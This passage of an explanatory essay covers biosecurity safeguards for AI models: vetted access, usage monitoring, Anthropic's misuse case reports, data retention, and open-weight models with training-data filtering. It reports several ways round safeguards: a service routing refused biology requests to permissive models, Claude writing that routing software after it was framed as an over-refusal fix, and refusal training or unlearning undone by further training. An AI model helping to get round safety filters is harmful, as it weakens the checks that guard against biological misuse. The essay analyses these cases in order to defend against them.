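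This is a good argument for tiers. A developer can admit many thousands of people to a level that covers ordinary drug research and only a few hundred to the level with the riskiest material. The calculation also overstates the danger, since it counts malicious people without considering how much the model would help each of them.

Unverified people can also gain access to verified accounts. A postdoc might lend a login to a visiting student to save a week of paperwork, or a thief might steal one. OpenAI forbids sharing credentials, and the Trusted Access terms give customers 24 hours to report suspected misuse or unauthorised access. The ban on sharing is hard for OpenAI to enforce because the student's questions may look just like the postdoc's.

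Approving projects as well as people deals with part of this. If a team has said that it is developing a test for one disease, a long series of questions about making a different pathogen spread looks suspicious, however good the team's credentials. Without the project description, the same questions might look like a virologist's normal work. An attacker can write a convincing description, but then has to keep to it or risk standing out. Project approval also burdens honest scientists, because research changes direction. A team that finds something unexpected may have to stop and explain itself before following it up, and six-month renewals would add more paperwork.

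OpenAI's main answer is to make the institution responsible. Its Trusted Access form covers background checks where appropriate, periodic reviews of who has access, and a named person who watches for insider threats. Colleagues and managers see things that an AI company can't, such as a researcher working odd hours on something unrelated to the grant. If someone uses the customer's credentials in a way that breaks the terms and a third party makes a claim over it, the customer must also pay OpenAI's costs, unless the customer is a government body that the law bars from agreeing to this.

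That last term gives a university a reason to supervise its staff, but I wouldn't describe it that way to the university's lawyers, because they may decide not to apply.

 It is also worth little in the worst case, since no university could pay for an epidemic.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published how many applicants it turns down or how often approved users misuse their access, so outsiders can't tell whether the checks stop anyone dangerous or mainly favor scientists with better paperwork.

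### How governments license dangerous pathogens

The United States has a much older system for deciding which scientists to trust. Under a 2002 law, a laboratory must register with the government before it may hold any pathogen or toxin on an official list. The laboratory needs biosafety and security plans, and a responsible official who makes sure staff follow them. The FBI checks each person who would have access against criminal, immigration and terrorism records. Approval lasts at most three years. For the most dangerous agents, the employer must also assess whether each person is suitable, and keep assessing them after they start work.

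AI companies have copied several parts of this system, including the responsible official and the focus on institutions, but they can't run the FBI's checks. A company can confirm that a passport is genuine, but it has no right to search intelligence files for the holder's name. The government also inspects registered laboratories, while an AI company mostly has to rely on what applicants write about their own controls.

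The pathogen rules also benefit scientists, because anyone whom the government turns down can ask for a review, and one registration system covers the whole country. A laboratory that wants both Claude and GPT-Rosalind has to satisfy two companies with different criteria, and someone whom one company rejects can try the other.

Accepting a pathogen registration as proof of trustworthiness would let developers skip their own checks for just a small number of people. Only a few hundred organisations in the United States hold listed pathogens, and most biologists never handle one, including many who design drugs or analyse genomes on a computer. The rules also exclude most citizens of countries that the US government regards as sponsors of terrorism, however good their record.

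Advice is also harder to contain than a pathogen. A laboratory can lock a freezer and count the vials, but an approved scientist can forward a model's answer to anyone in seconds. Licensing people to use a model therefore gives less protection than licensing them to hold a pathogen, even if the checks are equally good.

### Scientists with nobody to vouch for them

In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a virologist in Taiwan reports getting warnings and refusals while using a personal account for research. The virologist's university has no institutional account through which to set up trusted access. In another thread, *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a user of OpenAI's coding agent complains that trusted access seems to be available only in the United States, or is hard for individuals to get.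 Two forum posts can't show how common the problem is, but the published rules help explain why it arises.

GPT-Rosalind was open only to US-based organisations when it launched in April 2026, according to Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI starts offering a biology tuned AI LLM model* (2026). The Academic Plan is still for US universities. A university elsewhere can apply if it has the right commercial agreement with OpenAI, but a university that struggles to pay for journals is unlikely to have such an agreement. This leaves out some scientists who work where new epidemics often begin and who may be the first to need help with an unfamiliar virus.

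Small companies face a different obstacle. The controls OpenAI lists include separation of duties, meaning no one person can both grant access and use it unchecked. A pharmaceutical company has a compliance department to arrange this. A start-up with three employees may be just as trustworthy but has too few people to divide the work this way. Independent researchers can't meet such a standard, and retired scientists and people between jobs lose the access they had through their employers.

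These exclusions don't closely follow risk. A large institution has more people who could misuse an account, and the FBI's suspect in the anthrax case worked for the US Army. A large institution does give the AI company someone to hold responsible, but that is little evidence of whether an individual scientist can be trusted.

Sponsored access is the most promising remedy so far. Rosalind Biodefense is open to qualified businesses, nonprofits and academic teams from any country, and OpenAI pays for their use of the model. But OpenAI chooses whom to sponsor. Their projects also have to serve public health or defence against biological threats, so the programme doesn't help a botanist in Nairobi or a cancer researcher in Lima.

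Other institutions could vouch for users instead. A research funder already knows its grant holders and what they have promised to do, and a national academy of sciences or a regional public health agency could check people whom a company in San Francisco has no way of assessing. An established laboratory could vouch for a partner abroad. Under OpenAI's current rules, though, a GPT-Rosalind approval covers only an organisation's own internal work and authorised personnel. A sponsor would also hesitate to accept unlimited liability for a scientist it doesn't employ. To attract sponsors, developers will probably have to let them vouch for outsiders and limit their liability for what those outsiders do.

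## Monitoring use and holding users to account

AI companies monitor users because checking them before they get access can't show what they do with it afterwards. The companies keep records of conversations, search them for suspicious patterns and investigate some of the people involved. They may then close accounts and warn other companies or the authorities. Monitoring also covers the many users nobody has vetted.

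### What a series of requests can reveal

A user's purpose is rarely clear from one request but may become clear from several. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists kinds of misuse that may only show up across related requests, such as repeatedly probing the safeguards, coordinating across accounts or disguising a threat as routine research. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes an example from computer security. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Together the questions look more like preparation for a break-in, although the company's own security staff might ask both.

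Several flags on the same user are much stronger evidence of malice than one. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in a million is malicious, and that a filter flags 99% of malicious users' questions and 1% of everyone else's. Each flag then multiplies the odds that a user is malicious by 99. The chance is about 1 in 10,000 after one flag, 1 in 100 after two, and 1 in 2 after three.

But some harmless users, such as virologists, are flagged much more often than others. If the filter flags 90% of a virologist's harmless questions, each flag multiplies the odds that the virologist is an attacker by only about 1.1, and ten in a row less than triple them. To tell the virologist from an attacker, an investigator needs evidence that harmless virologists rarely produce, such as a false identity or an attempt to hide what the work is about.

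### From a flag to a closed account

At Anthropic, automated systems search the stored conversations and flag possible harm. A small group of approved reviewers can then read the flagged conversations, and a threat intelligence team investigates the most serious cases. If the team finds misuse, it bans the accounts it can link to the same people and uses what it learned to improve the safeguards.

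Investigations like this account for very few of the bans. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. That is about 63,000 a day, so software must make most of the decisions. The total covers every kind of violation, and Anthropic doesn't publish how many bans were related to biology.

OpenAI also combines automated detection with human reviewers. In its June 2025 policy on biology, OpenAI said it could suspend accounts, investigate users further and, in egregious cases, notify the police. More generally, OpenAI says it tells the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This test fits a threat against a particular person better than a research project that might produce something dangerous two years later.

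The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which reported that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT about making biological weapons or poisons since the summer of 2025. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell the authorities about any of the incidents, and no law required it to. Many of these users may have been curious or testing the model, and a police investigation can do lasting damage to an innocent person. But a suspension does little to stop someone who seriously intends harm, because they can open another account or use another company's model.

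### Five cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its unusually detailed chapter on biology describes five cases of possible misuse, none of which involved Fable or Mythos. Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers, their institutions and their countries. It knew of no other company that had published such evidence from its own platform.

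One investigation began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that could make chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes, more harmful. Such work can help vaccine developers, but it can also produce a more dangerous virus. The application gave the impression that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic found that the request came from a service that had dozens of life scientists as customers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude.

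Also in May, Anthropic found a researcher who was using Claude to study how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher was affiliated with a credible institution but had hidden their identity and location, and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The work could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, or help someone create a dangerous strain. Filters on the stronger models blocked this subject, so the researcher used Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help.

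A third account turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. In about an hour, one customer used Opus 5 to write a complete grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. A state-associated laboratory was to carry out the work. Claude's filters let the request through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the findings could also help someone strengthen one.

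The remaining cases concerned toxins, which can't spread from person to person. One researcher compiled data on animal venoms and built a system that used the data to design new molecules. The stated goal was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the system could also have produced harmful compounds. The researcher belonged to a state-supported programme in a country whose work on this class of toxins had already raised concerns in international assessments.

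Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and wrote its quarterly progress reports with Claude's help. The researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of some substances vague. Scientists sometimes do this to protect unpublished work, but it would also help someone hide a weapons project from the people who read the reports.

The filters hardly interfered with either toxin project. Anthropic says this was by design, because it built the filters to keep novices from making known weapons of catastrophic scale, and these users were trained scientists working on new compounds. Anthropic concludes that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. The cases are good evidence that filters aren't enough, but weaker evidence that vetting would work. Several of these people had real scientific posts and plausible medical projects, and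 might well have passed if they had lived in a supported country.

### Acting without knowing the purpose

Anthropic closed the researchers' accounts without claiming that any of them intended harm. According to an NBC News story quoted by Common Dreams, it found no concrete instance of a scientist trying to use Claude for nefarious purposes. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company erred on the side of caution because missing malicious activity could have severe consequences. A wrong ban sets back one laboratory's work, while a missed weapons programme could kill a great many people, so even a small chance of missing one can justify some wrong bans.

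Asking the scientists what they were doing might not have settled the matter, because they could have answered honestly and still been wrong. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most thought they were doing basic or defensive research because nobody had told them the programme's overall goal.

Anthropic also had a simpler reason to ban the researchers, because its regional restrictions barred them from using Claude at all. That was the reason it gave for both toxin projects. It therefore never had to decide whether the research alone justified a ban, and we can't tell from these cases how it would treat a scientist in a supported country who did the same work openly.

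Where the researchers worked also affected how others interpreted the cases. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who saw the report before its release, told Volz that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Weber's description goes well beyond what Anthropic says it knows. American government laboratories also study dangerous organisms, and OpenAI gives some of them special access for this work. There can be good reasons to trust one government's laboratories more than another's, but their conversations with AI may look much the same on their own.

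Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it regards as adversaries and found about 35 research efforts. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, describes all of them as potentially concerning, but Anthropic says most were ordinary civilian science and only some had notable dual-use potential. If that month was typical, most scientists who lose access under the regional rules are doing nothing dangerous.

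### When another company's model answers

Some customers of the service behind the chikungunya application disliked Claude's refusals, so the service's developer added its own fallback, which sent refused requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic's filter had blocked every request about the application that reached it, but this may have made little difference to the researchers if the other model gave them what they wanted.

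Anthropic banned the accounts in May, worked with partners to take down the network, and shared its findings with the affected AI companies and with governments. The operator returned within days. The service then began sending biology requests to more permissive models. Claude had written most of the software for this, because the developer had presented the job as a fix for excessive refusals. Meanwhile, the virus research continued, and Claude helped edit its results.

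The BioTIER test had already shown that a person refused by one model can often get an answer from another. The chikungunya case shows that a middleman can choose the permissive model for its customers.

It also shows that blocking can make monitoring harder. Once the service stopped sending its most sensitive requests to Claude, Anthropic could see only the harmless-looking ones, such as editing. The competitor could see the sensitive requests but perhaps not the grant application that explained them. The full series might have revealed the purpose, but the companies could assemble it only by sharing what each had seen.

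A warning from Anthropic doesn't oblige the company that receives it to act, and that company may permit research that Anthropic blocks. Also, if several companies act on one company's suspicion without checking it, a single mistake could shut an innocent scientist out of all the best models at once.

### Thirty days of records

Companies can only look for patterns in conversations they have kept. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it began keeping all requests to its Mythos-class models, and the answers, for 30 days. The rule covers Fable too. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, little changed for people with personal accounts, because the company already kept their conversations. The rule mainly affected businesses with "zero data retention", under which the AI company doesn't store requests or answers after processing them.

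By default, Anthropic employees cannot read the stored conversations. Approved reviewers can read them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Most research projects last much longer than a month, so the records will usually show only part of a project.

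Many businesses still objected. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a company may have to notify all its customers and change its contracts if it lets another supplier hold its data. In some industries, rules also limit who may read privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, so the customer needs its own staff to review anything the system flags. Anthropic had expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to a statement quoted by Channel Insider.

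Governments can also obtain stored conversations. In the second half of 2025, before the new rule, Anthropic received two legal demands for the content of conversations, covering eight accounts, and handed over data in both cases. These numbers are tiny for a service of this size, but they could grow as companies keep more data.

In August 2026, OpenAI offered businesses an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Conversations stay on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems search across related conversations for problems. If they find one, OpenAI learns how serious it is and what type of activity it involves, but its staff can't read the conversations.

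Anthropic changed course less than three months after introducing its rule, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Its new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets businesses keep the records in their own cloud storage while Anthropic's software searches them. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks, and planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible businesses can use Fable with zero data retention for internal work, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. The filters still check each of these businesses' requests as it arrives, but nobody can review a month of past requests.

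Anthropic sends its flags directly to the customer, whose own staff handle them, while OpenAI also receives a signal itself. Anthropic's approach should work well if a bank employee misuses the bank's account, because the bank wants to know and can question the employee. It would work badly if the customer itself were responsible for the misuse. The service in the chikungunya case used a zero-retention arrangement to hide its content, and an alert would only have shown its operator what Anthropic's software could detect. OpenAI's design seems better suited to such a case, since OpenAI would also be alerted and could close the account. Anthropic relies more on choosing eligible customers carefully, and can withdraw the arrangement if they abuse it.

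People with personal accounts have no such choice. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes a promise to enterprise customers, and Anthropic's system is also for businesses. A hospital may therefore be able to keep its questions about a patient out of an AI company's records, but the patient cannot do the same when asking about the illness at home. If people avoid asking about embarrassing or frightening symptoms because their questions may be recorded, monitoring also reduces the benefit of wide access.

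### What a wrongly banned scientist can do

A scientist who loses an account can appeal, but the company that closed it decides the appeal. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed. The share was about 3% in the previous half-year, according to figures republished by No AI Lockout, a users' campaign. Anthropic may have reviewed appeals more carefully, or it may have banned more accounts by mistake.

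Nobody can calculate the rate of wrongful bans from these numbers, because people who run thousands of fake accounts may not bother to appeal and some innocent people give up. Anthropic also doesn't break down the appeals by reason, so a biologist can't tell whether scientists usually win.

Companies can mistakenly suspend many accounts at once. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a reply on the company's behalf refers to a "mass suspension event" on 5 July 2026, which OpenAI later reported as resolved. The user complaining in the thread had lost an account the day before that event, so the general fix didn't apply. A specialised team had reviewed that case by hand and rejected the appeal.

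Biologists find it particularly hard to contest a ban, because a company that explained which request caused it would also help attackers avoid detection. Scientists in unsupported countries can't defend themselves by showing that their purpose was harmless, because using the service from there already breaks the rules.

Social media shows what an outside appeal might achieve. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions for users in the EU, disagreed with the platform 59% of the time when it could see the disputed content. But platforms were unable or unwilling to supply that content in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, according to the centre's *Transparency Report* (2026). An AI company would probably be even more reluctant to hand over conversations about dangerous biology. An outside body would need reviewers with biological training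 and permission to see sensitive material.

Storage that customers control could help them appeal. A university could use its own records to show that a flagged conversation belonged to an approved vaccine project, and OpenAI's plan expressly lets customers share such material when they appeal. A scientist with a personal account would have to rely on the company to keep the right conversations and read them fairly.

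### Whether outsiders can check the company's account

Anthropic let at least two outside experts read its September report before publication: Weber and Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Reading a report is a much weaker check than examining the conversations behind it. Journalists also can't ask the institutions for their side without knowing their names. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes a user of the social network X who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified".

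Anthropic also had something to gain. WDBO reported that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and the cases support its argument for trusted access and data retention. But Anthropic also made several embarrassing admissions in the report, including that a banned operator returned within days and that Claude wrote much of the software that sent biology requests elsewhere. A company interested only in publicity would be unlikely to disclose these facts, so the broad outline is believable. Readers still have to take Anthropic's word for how strong the evidence was against each researcher.

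Outside reviewers can find mistakes if a company shows them more than it publishes. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of an earlier Anthropic risk report about whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one when summarising a staff survey. Biology investigations would need stricter secrecy than a staff survey, but a few reviewers with security clearance could read the original conversations. They could check whether the military links were as clear as Anthropic says, and whether it treats similar research in supported countries the same way, without publicly identifying the scientists.

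## Models anyone can download

Filters, identity checks and monitoring work only while a company controls its model. A person who downloads an open-weight model gets it without the filters and can run it on their own machine, where nobody checks their identity or records the conversation. The developer can still put filters on its own website, but they affect only people who choose to use the model there.

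Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, comes with the download. But according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. The developer also can't recall the copies to fix a weakness discovered later.

Hardware is still a small obstacle. The largest open models have around a trillion parameters and won't run on an ordinary laptop, so most people who want to use one have to rent a powerful server. The company that rents out the server knows who is paying but doesn't normally see what they ask the model.

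### What open models do for access

Open models can be very cheap. In AISI's tests, a long cybersecurity exercise cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro (the last two are Chinese open models). The newest open models aren't always this cheap. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Once a model's weights are public, though, other companies can usually run it and compete on price.

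Open models also help keep data private. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can ask about a patient without sending anything to an AI company, and a patient with a good enough computer can do the same. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb told congressional investigators that it runs customised versions of Qwen, a Chinese model, on servers in the United States. The investigators agreed that this substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China.

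When Anthropic had to withdraw Fable and Mythos in June 2026, people who relied on open models could keep working. A scientist can also rerun an analysis years later on exactly the same model, which is hard with a commercial service that changes every few months. An open model may be the best adviser available to the paediatrician in Tehran and to the virologist in Taiwan whose university has no account with OpenAI.

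### How long withholding lasts

The best open models are a few months behind the best closed ones, which is close enough to affect the policies in the previous sections. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model had first reached each leading open model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several other flagship open models since 2024 were two to six months behind when they came out.

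The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry wrote for the research group Epoch AI, found in October that GLM-5.3, the top open model, scored about as well as the best closed models of March and April. Mantell and Stewart (2026) point out in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. In July, AISI had estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released in most of 2025.

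These figures may make open models look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to the tests they can see. Epoch AI also gave six models 11 tasks from its own office work, and the open ones struggled even with well-defined tasks such as coding. Raschka adds that companies with closed models may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

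None of these comparisons measures biology, and AISI warns against applying its results to other fields. Still, the comparisons give a rough idea of how long a filter can withhold an ability. Anthropic released Fable 5 with its biology filter on 9 June 2026. By 4 November, when Moonshot published Kimi's weights, people could download a model with a higher overall score. If Kimi is as good at biology as Fable 5, which we don't know, the filter kept that level of help from the public for about five months.

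A filter on a closed model therefore delays access to an ability instead of preventing it. The delay starts again with each new model, so the most advanced abilities stay behind a filter while older ones become available to everyone. Filtering is more useful if danger rises steeply with ability. Releasing a model that helps a trained team design something new would be much worse than releasing one that explains standard laboratory methods, and the filters would be holding back the first kind.

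AISI describes the gap in cybersecurity as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to strengthen their systems. A software company can fix a flaw within days, but developing a vaccine or passing a law on DNA sales takes far longer than three months. The delay also helps only if people use it to prepare, and a filter on a chatbot doesn't ensure that they will.

### The House chairs' report and the case for openness

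Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so policymakers in Washington now treat openness as a matter of trade and national security. On 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation, the Republican chairs of the House committees on homeland security and on the Chinese Communist Party reported that American companies are adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They also found that much of this use is hard to track.

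The chairs compare Chinese models to Huawei telecoms equipment, which small American carriers kept buying because it worked and cost little. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. A model may be harder to remove than a radio mast, because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. The food delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families. It estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system could take six months, although it could switch away from most of them more easily.

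The report also accuses Chinese developers of copying American models through fraudulent accounts, and China's government of using cheap models to make other countries dependent. Its main example of misuse is computer hacking. It cites an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete tools for breaking into computers about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had thought Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. According to the chairs, someone could remove the Z.ai model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

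*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building an American open-weight alternative. These measures may well protect companies from depending on a foreign supplier. They would do very little about biological weapons, because someone planning an attack could still download a Chinese model. An American open model would be just as impossible to monitor or recall, so a model's knowledge matters more for this purpose than its country of origin.

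The Chinese response was that the inquiry is political. When the committees asked DoorDash for documents in August, *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who said such actions would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper is not neutral, but the committee chairs admit that no American developer yet offers the same combination of price, performance and flexibility.

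Supporters of openness also say it helps defenders. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders, and a hospital can't keep up with a criminal gang that changes its tactics in a week. The objection is even stronger in biology, where defenders can't distribute a vaccine as quickly as they can copy software.

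In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) makes a more unusual case for openness, because he accepts that it could lead to a great many deaths. He estimates that open models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would lead to about 100,000 deaths a year on average, almost all from a small added chance of a very deadly pandemic. He puts this chance at somewhat more than 0.1% a year and notes that COVID-19 killed about 30 million people. Multiplying the two gives at least 30,000 deaths a year, so his total seems to allow for a higher probability or deadlier outbreaks. He stresses that the estimate is very uncertain, and it depends heavily on how many people would try.

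Greenblatt nevertheless thinks that releasing such models probably does more good than harm. Outside researchers can study an open model's inner workings and alter it freely, which may help them learn how to control much more powerful systems. He believes losing control of those systems could kill far more people than a pandemic. People who worry less about that will think the benefit doesn't justify the risk. Greenblatt says he wouldn't actively campaign for the releases, and he expects to change his mind once models can speed up the development of new biological weapons.

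A reader of Greenblatt's essay said that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones. If so, developers could get much of the research benefit by publishing small models and keeping the largest ones closed for longer. Greenblatt replied that researchers do use some fairly large models and that he expects them to move to bigger ones.

### Leaving hazardous material out of training

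A model's lack of hazardous knowledge is one safeguard that remains after the model is downloaded. Removing a filter can't expose information the model never learned. Developers can try to keep that knowledge out by excluding hazardous documents from the training data.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough public test of this idea. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on the same kind of text with and without a filter. The filter had two stages because the text contained hundreds of millions of documents, too many to examine closely. First, a simple program approved every document that contained fewer than two terms from a list. This cleared more than 91% of the documents with little computation. A small AI classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then read the rest and judged which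 were really about hazardous biology.

The researchers tried a strict and a milder version of the filter. The strict version removed every document the word search had flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in the final phase. The milder version used the classifier in the final phase, which kept nearly half of the flagged documents. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model, so the extra computing is a weak reason for a developer that trains its own models not to filter.

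The researchers tested the filtered models with a public set of multiple-choice questions about dual-use biology, which are harmless in themselves but stand in for more dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original set, so the researchers removed items that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model couldn't compare the options. In that format, the filtered models did about as well as guessing.

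Filtering caused no measurable loss in the models' general knowledge, common sense or reading. But O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genomics out of these tests because those subjects overlap with what the filter removes. A historian or a lawyer would notice no difference, but the study doesn't measure how much worse the models would be for a virologist.

The main question for an open model is whether someone can teach it the knowledge that was filtered out of its training data. The researchers tested this by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps of such training, but the filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000. However, each attempt took only about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and a well-funded group could afford to try for much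 longer.

Filtering fails when the user supplies the information. In one test, the researchers put a passage containing the answer before each question, and the filtered models did well because they could still read and reason. This is a serious weakness now that AI agents can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could find whatever a search tool can, so the model adds little. But a model that picks out the right public material can still create what Bostrom called an attention hazard.

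A company with a closed model could make use of the same weakness by training the model without the hazardous material and connecting it to a library of that material only for verified scientists. The public version would then reveal much less if its filter failed, and the scientists could still get help with their work.

It is also unclear how well the method works on the largest models. The researchers didn't try to make their models competitive, and the largest open models have more than a hundred times as many parameters. A larger model may be better at inferring what the filter removed. Several leading developers say they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had said precisely what it removed or how it checked the result. Greenblatt guesses that filtering or similar measures might cut the risk from an open model by a factor of two or three.

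### Removing knowledge afterwards

Developers often prefer to deal with hazardous knowledge after training, because retraining a large model from scratch is extremely expensive. Unlearning methods adjust a finished model so that it no longer shows knowledge of a subject, but the knowledge may still be there. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that describes such adjustments as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain, which is why a little more training can restore them.

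The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the best methods of this type, which scrambles a model's internal processing when a hazardous subject comes up. With ordinary questions, it worked about as well as filtering. Unlike filtering, it also stopped the model from using hazardous material in the prompt. But it wore off quickly when they trained the model further, even on ordinary encyclopedia text. A company that adapted such a model for customer service could therefore accidentally destroy the safeguard.

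EleutherAI, the research group that led *Deep Ignorance*, argues in a blog post that suppressing knowledge after training is plausible only when people have to use the model through a service that its developer monitors. For an open model, filtering and circuit breaking worked best together, though no combination withstood every attack the researchers tried. They also taught the models false biology, hoping it would displace accurate knowledge. This didn't help, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because the false documents still taught them the vocabulary.

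### Testing a model before its release

A developer can't take back an open model, so before release it has to judge how dangerous malicious users could make it. OpenAI did this in August 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in more than five years. Its researchers studied a worst case in which a skilled group made the model as dangerous as possible. They concluded that this version would fall short of o3, the company's best closed model at the time, in biology and cybersecurity. They also thought it might slightly increase the biological ability available in open models, but wouldn't increase it substantially.

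This is a much better basis for a release than testing the model with its safeguards on, because some users will remove them. But the comparison with o3 is only limited reassurance, since o3 had already outscored nearly all the expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Comparing a new model with existing open ones can also make every release look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing, if each developer releases a model that is only slightly more dangerous than the last.

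Government institutes tested open models in 2026, but their published results cover hacking more than biology. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at cyber tasks when it was released, but that it was still well behind the strongest closed American models. For judging biological risk, a similar public assessment of what Kimi K3.1 Pro or Ergo could do in biology after determined tampering would be far more useful than another general test score.

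### Biological design tools are mostly open

Biological design tools are usually open. Most come from academic groups that publish their work so that others can check and improve it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of those judged potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open. That would fit 8 tools out of 13, so the group is probably small, and a couple of decisions by individual laboratories could change the percentage a lot.

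The survey found no link between how easily someone could misuse a tool and how accessible it was. This suggests that developers have seldom considered misuse when deciding whether to publish. Bengio and colleagues report that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards, which also suggests this. Checking who uses risky tools can help with new tools, but it can't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

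Some developers have tried leaving dangerous data out of a model's training. Evo 2, an open model trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA from across the living world, can write long stretches of genetic code. Its developers designed the training data to exclude viruses known to infect humans. A later study found that other researchers could restore a modest part of the missing ability by training the model further. Chan and colleagues conclude that leaving out data is not enough by itself.

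Evo 2 seems to have been easier to retrain than the language models in *Deep Ignorance*, although the two studies are hard to compare because they measured such different things. One possible reason is that design tools learn directly from genetic sequences, which scientists have been collecting in public databases for decades. Finding data to fill the gap in a design tool may therefore be easier than finding text to teach a chatbot a whole subject.

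According to Chan and colleagues, no published study has yet used AI to design a new human pathogen from start to finish and confirmed in the laboratory that it works. The same family of models has produced working viruses that infect only bacteria, which could lead to treatments for infections that antibiotics no longer cure. A rule that closed off every powerful design tool would also delay this work.

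### Restricting the data itself

Filtering protects the public only from models whose developers choose to do it, and a developer who keeps the hazardous data in may end up with a model that sells better to biologists. If the data were not public, even a careless developer could not train on it. In February 2026, more than 100 researchers backed a proposal, published in *Science*, to sort new biological data into levels of risk, much as biologists already sort laboratories, and restrict only a small part. Scientists would have to apply to use the most sensitive data, such as new measurements of how genetic changes make a virus more dangerous.

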